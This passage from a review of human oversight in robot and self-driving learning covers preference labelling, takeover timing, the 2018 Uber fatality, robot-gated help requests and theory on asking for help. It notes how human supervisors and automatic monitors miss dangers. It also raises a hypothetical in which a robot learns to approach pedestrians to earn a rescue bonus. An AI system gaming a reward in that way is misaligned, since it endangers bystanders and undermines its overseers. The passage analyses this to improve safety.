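Short clips also leave out what comes before and after. DROPJ's 20-step clips cover about 0.6 seconds at the pace the person drove. A robot moving at 1.5 m per second would travel 90 cm in that time, so a clip could end just before contact. A clip that starts with a car on the grass and shows it steering back onto the road looks like good driving, although the car should never have been on the grass. Kazantzidis and colleagues skipped pairs that compared such a clip with one of a car leaving the road, because neither a preference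 nor a tie seemed right.

In real situations, people judge an action partly by what came before it. When participants in *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* faced the same choice again after watching the shocks, about a third switched, mostly to share the pain more equally. A pedestrian who has already stepped aside for the robot twice may judge a third close pass more harshly than a labeller who sees only the third. Longer clips would help, but they take longer to judge and give the simulator's errors more time to build up.

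### Wrong answers and second opinions

Some of these problems would make answers erratic, and Kazantzidis and colleagues tested how well DROPJ tolerates erratic answers. They first changed 60% of the answers about pairs in which both clips were safe. The return fell a little and the car still stayed almost entirely off the grass, while versions trained on plain preferences got much worse. DROPJ's labels for such pairs stay between 0.25 and 0.75, so a wrong answer does less damage.

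Mistakes about unsafe clips were far more harmful. DROPJ partly withstood errors in up to 10% of those answers but broke down beyond 15%. Such errors have a similar effect to lowering the safety weight. If people reverse 15% of their answers about similar pairs, the average label falls from 1 to 0.85, so the safe clip can score only about 1.7 points higher than the unsafe one.

Real disagreement was well below that level. A second person answered the same 600 queries as the first.

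| Outcome | At least one clip unsafe | Both clips safe |
|---|---|---|
| Both people answered and agreed | 287 | 75 |
| Both people answered and disagreed | 6 | 22 |
| Only one person answered | 32 | 6 |

Both people skipped the remaining 172. When both answered, they disagreed on 2% of the pairs with an unsafe clip and 23% of the others. These figures make the method look somewhat better than it is, because at least one person skipped 35% of all the queries, and those were often the unclear ones. The second person also treated most borderline cases at the edge of the road as safe, which is probably why the car trained on those answers drove close to the grass slightly more often.

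Kazantzidis and colleagues also tried detecting mistakes automatically. Several reward models, trained on answers known to be correct, predict each new answer. The system prompts the person to check their answer again if it is far from the prediction or if the models' predictions differ too much. In a preliminary test, this easily caught obvious mistakes.

None of this tests whether people judge clips as they would judge real driving, because both labellers watched the same simulated clips. If a close pass looks tamer on a screen than it would feel from the pavement, both labellers can wrongly agree that it is fine. Reward models trained on their answers would repeat the mistake, so the automatic check would not detect it. Adding labellers would average out individual slips but not a bias they all share.

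### Are calm judgements better?

Defenders of hypothetical queries can reply that people's judgements of real behaviour are not always more trustworthy. The students in front of the mice had 20 seconds to decide and rated their discomfort at 5.3 out of 7 on average. Somebody who has just jumped out of a robot's way may be too shaken to notice that it had already begun to brake. A labeller can replay the clip, as DROPJ allows, and check whether the robot touched anyone.

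This is a good argument for using a recording to judge what happened, but a weaker one for using it to judge how bad it was, because fright is part of the harm. Colman and colleagues cite research on the "hot-cold empathy gap", which finds that calm people underestimate how much strong feelings will affect their preferences. A calm viewer may therefore see more accurately that the robot missed the pedestrian, but underestimate how unpleasant the near miss was.

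Having time to think doesn't guarantee care, either. Fitzgerald cites a survey of 31 experiments, in virtually all of which people's choices were less scattered around the predicted values when the stakes were real. A labeller on the four-hundredth pair of the day has plenty of time but little incentive to think carefully.

### A paired experiment

Researchers could settle much of this with a robot that passes consenting volunteers at harmless distances. On each trial, it would either squeeze past at 0.6 m or wait and then pass at 1.5 m. Cameras would record every pass, and engineers would recreate it in a simulator with the same movements, so that errors in the simulator couldn't explain any difference in the answers. Four groups would then say which behaviour they preferred:

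- volunteers whom the robot had just passed
- people watching recordings of the real passes, with replay
- people watching the simulated versions, with replay
- people watching the simulated versions who know that the robot will follow their answers when it passes them afterwards

Comparing the volunteers with the people who watched recordings would show the combined effect of being there and of judging without time pressure. Some volunteers could also watch their own recordings a day later, to help separate the two effects. Any difference between judgments of recordings and of simulated clips would come from the simulation, including viewers' knowledge that nothing had really happened. The last group would show whether real consequences close the gap, as they did for spending, without the need to deceive anyone.

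The main result would be the difference between the groups in the share of people who prefer waiting. This measures the change in the comparison itself, which Fitzgerald argues researchers need to know. If 80% of volunteers preferred waiting but only 65% of those watching simulated clips did, groups of about 140 people each would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The main test would best use different people in each group, because Schmidt and Bijmolt found larger differences when the same people answered both ways. The researchers could also fit a reward model to each group's answers and check whether the two models would lead the robot to choose different gaps.

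The experiment couldn't include real collisions. This may not matter much, because people don't need to be on the pavement to know that hitting someone is terrible. They are more likely to judge clips and reality differently when weighing a close pass against a delay, which researchers can stage safely. The choice between a wet verge and a cyclist would be harder to stage. Researchers could use a foam cyclist, but then even the people on the pavement would be judging a hypothetical injury.

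## Do people step in soon enough, and can the machine ask instead?

An operator walking behind a real robot doesn't have to imagine anything, but can't pause or replay the scene either. Suppose a car is travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h), and its supervisor takes 1.5 seconds to notice a danger, decide that the car isn't going to deal with it, and press the brake. The car covers 22.5 m before it even begins to slow down. Its total stopping distance is

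$$D = v t + \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

where $v$ is the speed, $t$ is the delay and $b$ is the braking rate. With firm braking at 7 m/s², the second term adds another 16 m. The table shows what happens if a pedestrian is 30 m ahead when the danger first becomes visible.

| Delay | Distance covered before braking | Speed on reaching the pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 7.5 m | The car stops 6 m short |
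| 1.0 s | 15 m | 3.9 m/s |
| 1.5 s | 22.5 m | 11 m/s |
| 2.0 s | 30 m | 15 m/s |

The two operators in the GAINS experiment often chose takeover moments more than a third of a second apart, time enough to travel 5 m at this speed.

The pavement robot is slower but works closer to people. At 1.5 m/s, it travels 2.25 m during a 1.5-second delay. To take over at a gap of 0.6 m, the operator has to start reacting at 2.85 m, when the robot could still be about to pass normally. An operator who waits to be sure that it has made a mistake will take over too late.

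### Watching for a stall

In most simulated experiments on takeovers, a program steps in when the robot's latest action is bad enough. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) checked whether people behave this way. Eight people with experience in remote robot control supervised a simulated arm as it learned three tasks. The researchers trained a reference policy for each task and used its value function to estimate how good each action was and how close the arm was to finishing.

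The robot's latest action was about equally good whether or not the person stepped in, but before takeovers, progress had levelled off or reversed over the preceding steps. A rule based on recent progress caught 61% of takeovers in data held back for testing, compared with 45% for a rule based on the latest action. Both rules raised many false alarms, and only 18% of the moments the progress rule flagged were takeovers.

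The corrections were often poor. The person's action was better than the robot's in 52% to 70% of cases, depending on the participant, and 30% of takeovers left the arm further from its goal than before. This is partly because controlling an arm remotely is awkward, but ordinary demonstrations scored considerably better than corrections on the same measure.

The study didn't test how people respond to danger. Nothing in it could get hurt, and participants were supposed to intervene when the robot was failing or making too little progress, so it isn't surprising that they took over after stalls. People watching for collisions may well behave differently. But supervisors who rely on stalls to decide when to intervene will miss some dangers, because a robot can make good progress towards its destination while heading straight for a pedestrian.

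The findings also matter for learning from takeovers. RLIF penalises the last action before a takeover, but if people react to several seconds of poor progress, that action may be no worse than the ones before it. Teegavarapu and colleagues' method, also called Q-OIL, instead gives a small bonus $b$ to the steps the person controls. The robot is then more likely to explore what the person did, without having to copy it exactly.

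A bonus like this could backfire. With a bonus of 0.5 and a discount of 0.9, ordinary reinforcement learning would credit the step before the takeover with 0.45, and the pavement robot could learn to approach pedestrians in order to be rescued. Q-OIL prevents this by learning two value functions. $Q_{\text{task}}$ learns from the task reward alone, and the policy follows a second one, trained towards

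$$r + b + \gamma \, Q_{\text{task}}(s', a')$$

where $r$ is the task reward and $b$ is zero unless the person is in control. The value of the next step comes from $Q_{\text{task}}$, which contains no bonuses, so the bonus never spreads back to the steps that caused the takeover.

On a real two-armed robot, Q-OIL put a bottle into a backpack's side pocket in 50% of attempts, while a similar method without the bonus never managed it. The person also controlled less of the training (18% of steps, down from 25%). Q-OIL doesn't reward a dangerous approach, but unlike RLIF, it doesn't penalise one unless the task reward already does.

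### Learning from late takeovers

A policy that copies late takeovers learns to make last-moment rescues but not to avoid needing them. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) measured this effect in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, using a simulated walking figure supervised by a program. With equal amounts of data, policies trained with HG-DAgger on the latest takeovers failed about three times as often as those trained on the earliest.

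Their remedy, LfDI, asks the supervisor afterwards how late each takeover was, on a scale of four levels:

1. The car has made a minor mistake.
2. It will crash within ten steps if nobody steps in, or has made a similarly serious mistake.
3. It will crash or leave the road unless somebody acts immediately.
4. It has already crashed, or the takeover came too late to prevent it.

LfDI assumes that the supervisor adds up the car's recent mistakes and steps in when the total cost exceeds a threshold $\alpha$, which is higher for a more distracted or more trusting supervisor. The reported level serves as $\alpha$. Suppose segment A ended in a takeover at level 3, and segment B passed without one while the supervisor's threshold was 2. Then

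$$\text{cost}(A) > 3 \ge 2 \ge \text{cost}(B)$$

so A must be worse than B. If A had ended in a takeover at level 1 and B had passed at level 3, nothing would follow, because B might have contained larger mistakes that the supervisor let go. LfDI fits a cost function to the valid comparisons using the Bradley-Terry model. Comparisons across many segments can reveal which of the steps before a takeover were at fault, whereas Expert Intervention Learning (EIL) has to label a fixed number of them as bad.

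Policies trained on the comparisons alone failed in 99% of drives on a simulated motorway. LfDI therefore also adds random errors to the supervisor's own actions and trains the cost function to predict the size of each error. The policy then learns to imitate the supervisor and keep the predicted cost low. People supervised the training in three simulated road scenes. The table gives the share of test drives in which the finished policy crashed, left the road or drove on the wrong side.

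| Scene | HG-DAgger | EIL | LfDI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 85% | 100% | 34% |
| Roundabout | 36% | 30% | 24% |
| Junction | 45% | 44% | 40% |

The gain was largest on the motorway, where Zhu and colleagues had also collected the most takeovers, more than 2,200. The quality of the lateness labels mattered too. When they replaced the supervisors' reports with the thresholds the supervisors had been given as guidance, the motorway failure rate rose from 34% to 58%.

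Supervisors also delayed without being encouraged to. Sometimes they didn't react in time, and sometimes they saw a mistake developing but waited to see whether the car would recover. Some took control too late to prevent a crash. LfDI can learn from those crashes, and part of its success came from extra drives with no supervisor, in which every failure counted as level 4. Without those drives, the motorway failure rate was 50%. This is sensible in a simulator, but on a real road it would mean learning from the accidents that supervision was supposed to prevent.

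### A death under supervision

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car with a supervisor in the driver's seat hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and failed to predict her path. It detected an emergency with 1.2 seconds left. Uber's engineers, worried about false alarms, had programmed a one-second pause before emergency action, so the warning sounded only 0.2 seconds before the car hit her at 39 mph (63 km/h).

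The supervisor had been looking down for most of the last six seconds. The board found that the probable cause was the supervisor's failure to watch the road while distracted by a phone, and that an attentive person would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also criticised Uber for assessing risks poorly, overseeing its supervisors weakly and doing too little to prevent automation complacency, the tendency to stop checking a system that usually works. Uber had previously put two people in each test car but had since cut this to one.

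Banning phones would help, but attention fades even without them. In experiments published in 1948, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock hand for occasional double jumps. They missed about 16% of the jumps in the first half hour and about 26% in the second. This is awkward for engineers. Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation* explains that they automate a task because a machine does it better, then leave a person to watch for the rare cases in which it doesn't.

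More recent evidence comes from drivers who supervise their own cars. When the US road safety regulator closed an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot in 2024, it reported 59 crashes in which the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds, including 19 in which it had been visible for at least ten. Some delays are therefore far longer than the 1.5 seconds assumed above. The figures don't measure how often drivers fail to step in, because they leave out every takeover that worked.

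Supervision may therefore get worse as the policy improves. Saunders and colleagues found that a safer policy provides fewer examples of danger per hour. It also gives the person watching less to do, so they are more likely to miss the examples that remain.

### Asking when the situation is new or risky

Designers can build a robot-gated system, in which the robot requests help and the person can do something else until it does. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) uses two tests to determine when the robot should ask.

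The first test is for novelty. Several policies learn from different random samples of the person's demonstrations, and the robot asks for help when their chosen actions differ too much. The second is for risk, which the robot estimates as

$$\text{Risk}(s,a) = 1 - \hat Q(s,a)$$

where $\hat Q$ is the estimated probability of eventually completing the task, discounted for delay. This test is for situations that are familiar but difficult, such as fitting a ring over a peg. Either test can trigger a request. The robot takes back control when its own action would be close to the person's and the risk has fallen below the median of its past values.

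The designers choose how often the robot should ask, and ThriftyDAgger sets the thresholds to match. If the target rate is 1% and the robot has visited 10,000 states, the risk threshold is the level that 100 of those states exceeded. In simulated training on the ring task, novelty triggered a request on 1.15% of steps and risk on 0.79%.

| Method | Steps under human control per training attempt | Success without help afterwards |
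|---|---|---|
| Person decides (HG-DAgger) | 20 | 57% |
| ThriftyDAgger | 44 | 73% |
| ThriftyDAgger, novelty only | 8 | 49% |
| ThriftyDAgger, risk only | 35 | 49% |

The robot learned more when it decided when to ask for help, but the person also drove for twice as long, so better timing may not explain the whole gain. A second experiment gives clearer evidence that letting the robot ask reduces the person's effort. Ten people each looked after three simulated robots. The robots completed 9.2 tasks on average with ThriftyDAgger, while the person played a memory card game between requests. They completed 5.1 with HG-DAgger, even though the person had no game to play and watched all three robots.

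ThriftyDAgger defines risk as the chance of not finishing the task, which is different from the chance of hurting somebody. Its budget for requests also doesn't depend on how much danger there is. If the robot moves from quiet streets to crowded ones, risky states become more common in its records, and the threshold rises to keep requests near 1%.

*ASKDAGGER* (Luijkx, Ajanovic and colleagues, 2025) instead lets designers set a target for mistakes, such as requiring the robot to ask about 90% of the plans that would fail. When the robot is unsure, it shows a person its planned action before carrying it out, and the person approves it or demonstrates a better one. From the answers, the system estimates how uncertain the robot tends to be when it is wrong, and adjusts its threshold for asking. The robot also asks about some plans at random, since otherwise it would learn little about mistakes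 it was confident in. But random checks rarely find rare dangers. If one plan in 10,000 is dangerous and the robot checks 10% of its plans at random, those checks will find one dangerous plan in every 100,000 plans on average.

### Learning when a person would step in

A robot can also learn from earlier takeovers when to ask for help. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) describes one such method, AIM. A person watches the first two drives and takes over as usual. AIM then trains a function to score the person's actions −1, and the robot's action in the same state +1 if it is clearly different. Temporal-difference learning spreads these scores to earlier steps, so a high score can warn of a mistake that is still to come. The robot asks for help when its next action scores in the top 5% of those it has recorded. As the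 policy comes to agree with the person, fewer of its actions are labelled +1 and it asks less often.

In the MetaDrive simulator, with 2,000 steps of the supervisor's time, AIM's policy completed 82% of test drives, compared with 61% for HG-DAgger's, 58% for ThriftyDAgger's and 84% for the supervisor. AIM's requests for help also came in more sensible places, such as near traffic cones and a roadblock, while ThriftyDAgger was still requesting help on clear road.

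The choice of signal matters. In one recorded drive, the car in front suddenly turned, and the supervisor judged that a takeover was necessary. AIM's score reacted, but a novelty test based on disagreement between policies didn't.

The supervisor in all these experiments was a neural network, which doesn't get tired. The comparison with HG-DAgger counts every step the supervisor has to watch under HG-DAgger, but only the steps the supervisor controls under AIM. AIM's car drove about 7,700 steps, and nobody needed to watch about 5,800 of them. This saves labour, but nobody would have noticed if AIM had failed to ask for help during those steps.

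### Recovering without a person

Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene*, go further and have the robot rescue itself. Their system estimates how close the robot is to success, as a value $V_t$ between 0 and 1, and monitors how quickly the value is rising:

$$R_t = (1 - V_t) \sum_{i=0}^{K-1} \gamma_r^i \, \big[\epsilon - (V_{t-i} - V_{t-i-1})\big]$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the expected gain per step, $K$ is the number of recent steps considered and $\gamma_r$ gives older steps less weight. A large $R_t$ means progress has stalled for some time. The system then searches its records for a similar failure, finds a good state that the robot reached afterwards, and steers the robot towards it.

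On five tasks with a real robot arm, such as inserting a memory module and folding a towel, UniIntervene raised the average success rate from 81% to 88% and cut the share of steps under human control from 34% to 15%. The success rates come from only 20 attempts per task, so the evidence is stronger for the reduction in human effort than for the improvement in success.

This measure is well suited to detecting stalls, the problem that prompted most takeovers in the Q-OIL study, but it can miss danger. Suppose the expected gain is 0.02 per step and the pavement robot gains exactly that as it heads towards both its destination and a pedestrian. Every term in the sum is zero, so $R_t$ stays at zero until the collision. The value would fall in time to prevent the collision only if the system had already learned that getting close to a pedestrian leads to failure. Deng and colleagues acknowledge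 that the trigger may come too late if the value estimate is poor, and that recovery is less reliable for failures missing from the records. They leave unsafe and unfamiliar cases to people.

Its successor, described in *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), learns during training when to let the policy act, when to steer it back to a demonstrated path and when to run a pre-programmed routine. It reached an average success rate of 90% on a similar set of tasks, with people controlling 0.77% of steps. A person still has to be available to override the robot, mainly early in training, when the policy may enter unsafe states. On a ring-moving task, people controlled the robot for 0.3% of a 131-minute training run, or about 24 seconds. If the person has to watch the whole run to provide those 24 seconds, the job is much like watching Mackworth's clock.

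### What asking for help can guarantee

Some theorists have studied whether a machine that asks for help can avoid irreversible mistakes. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) starts with an example that shows why a machine can't avoid them without help. In one world, action $a$ earns 1 point at every step, and action $b$ leads to a trap where the machine earns nothing for ever. In another world, the two actions are swapped. The machine doesn't know which world it is in, and can only find out by trying an action. If it starts by choosing $a$ with probability $p$, it falls into the trap immediately with probability $1-p$ in the first world and $p$ in the second. These add up to 1, so whatever the algorithm, the risk is at least 50% in one of the worlds.

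Many standard guarantees for reinforcement learning avoid this problem by assuming that there are no traps or that the machine starts afresh after each attempt. Kosoy instead lets the machine hand individual decisions to an adviser. The adviser must never enter a trap, and in every state must have at least some small minimum probability of choosing the best long-term action. The machine starts with a finite list of hypotheses about how the world works and how the adviser behaves, one of which must be true. It acts alone only if, under every hypothesis it still considers plausible, the adviser would sometimes take the same action. Since the adviser never enters traps, such an action is safe as long as the machine still considers the true hypothesis plausible.

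The machine's average loss compared with the best policy then shrinks as the time horizon grows, and it needs help on a shrinking share of steps. If the horizon becomes 16 times as long, the bound on average loss halves and the bound on the number of requests only doubles. The theorem covers only finite numbers of states and actions, and it assumes the reward function is known, which a machine that learns from feedback would also have to learn.

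Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, drop the list of hypotheses. Let $\mu_t(x,y)$ be the probability of avoiding catastrophe at step $t$ when the machine takes action $y$ in situation $x$. The chance of getting through all $T$ steps is the product of these probabilities. A risk of 0.1% per step sounds small, but over 1,000 steps it leaves only a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe. They therefore measure the machine by how far its overall chance falls short of that of a human mentor who follows a fixed policy $\pi^m$:

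$$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, \pi^m(x_t)) - \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, y_t)$$

Ordinary learning theory requires only that the average loss per step approach zero. By that standard, a machine that caused 100 catastrophes in 10,000 steps and 1,000 in a million would be improving. Plaut and colleagues want the total $R_T$ to approach zero.

Their main assumption is that the mentor's advice carries over to similar situations:

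$$\big|\mu_t(x, \pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x, \pi^m(x'))\big| \le L \, \lVert x - x' \rVert$$

If the machine is in $x$ but uses the mentor's answer for $x'$, the added risk is at most $L$ times the distance between the two situations. For example, if $L = 0.1$ and the distance is 0.2, the added risk is at most 2 percentage points.

Even this isn't enough in general. They prove that a machine whose rate of asking falls towards zero can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor never would. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class of rules simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting, where mistakes are harmless, then both $R_T$ and the rate of asking can approach zero as $T$ grows. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) uses the same basic rule, which is to act alone if the current state is close to relevant earlier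 queries and to ask otherwise.

These results justify asking in principle, but they compare the machine with its mentor. If the mentor would also have hit the cyclist, the machine can do the same and still have no shortfall. The results also assume that help arrives within the same step. A car at 15 m/s travels 22.5 m while it waits 1.5 seconds for an answer, so in practice it needs to ask early or have a safe way to wait. The pavement robot can usually stop, and ASkDAgger's robot can show its plan before it moves, but a car in the middle of a swerve can't do either.

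### Can a machine recognise a danger it has never met?

Asking also depends on the machine detecting that it needs help. Some new dangers look unfamiliar, and a novelty test should detect these. In Road Runner, for example, such a test might have brought the overseer back at the unfamiliar corner where Saunders and colleagues' classifier failed, without identifying what was wrong there.

Other dangers look ordinary, like the ice hidden under fallen leaves. The pavement robot's policies may all carry on as they would on dry leaves, so the novelty test isn't triggered. The risk test doesn't help either, because the robot has always reached its destination after crossing leaves. Hoque and colleagues recommend trusting the risk estimate only near states the robot has trained on. Dry leaves and leaves over ice look almost identical to the robot but require different actions. If the mentor can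 tell them apart, this breaks Plaut and colleagues' assumption about similar situations.

AIM's success with the turning car doesn't show that a robot will ask for help in time when it meets an unfamiliar danger, because its supervisor had been demonstrating how to drive in the same kind of traffic. A more direct test would leave one kind of danger, such as cyclists, out of the training data and count how often the robot asks for help early enough for somebody to act. Researchers would also have to count needless requests, since a robot that asks at every step would pass easily. They could run the test in an engineered simulator, where the robot's mistakes would hurt nobody.

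The Uber crash shows how hard it is to balance the two kinds of error. The safety board found that the software wasn't designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, so it couldn't properly predict what Herzberg would do. However, its classification of her kept changing, starting more than five seconds before the impact, which was a sign that something was wrong. If the car had sounded an alarm then, even a supervisor who needed 2.5 seconds to look up and brake could have stopped in time. But such software may also reclassify many harmless objects on an ordinary drive, and a supervisor who hears an alarm each time will soon learn to ignore it.
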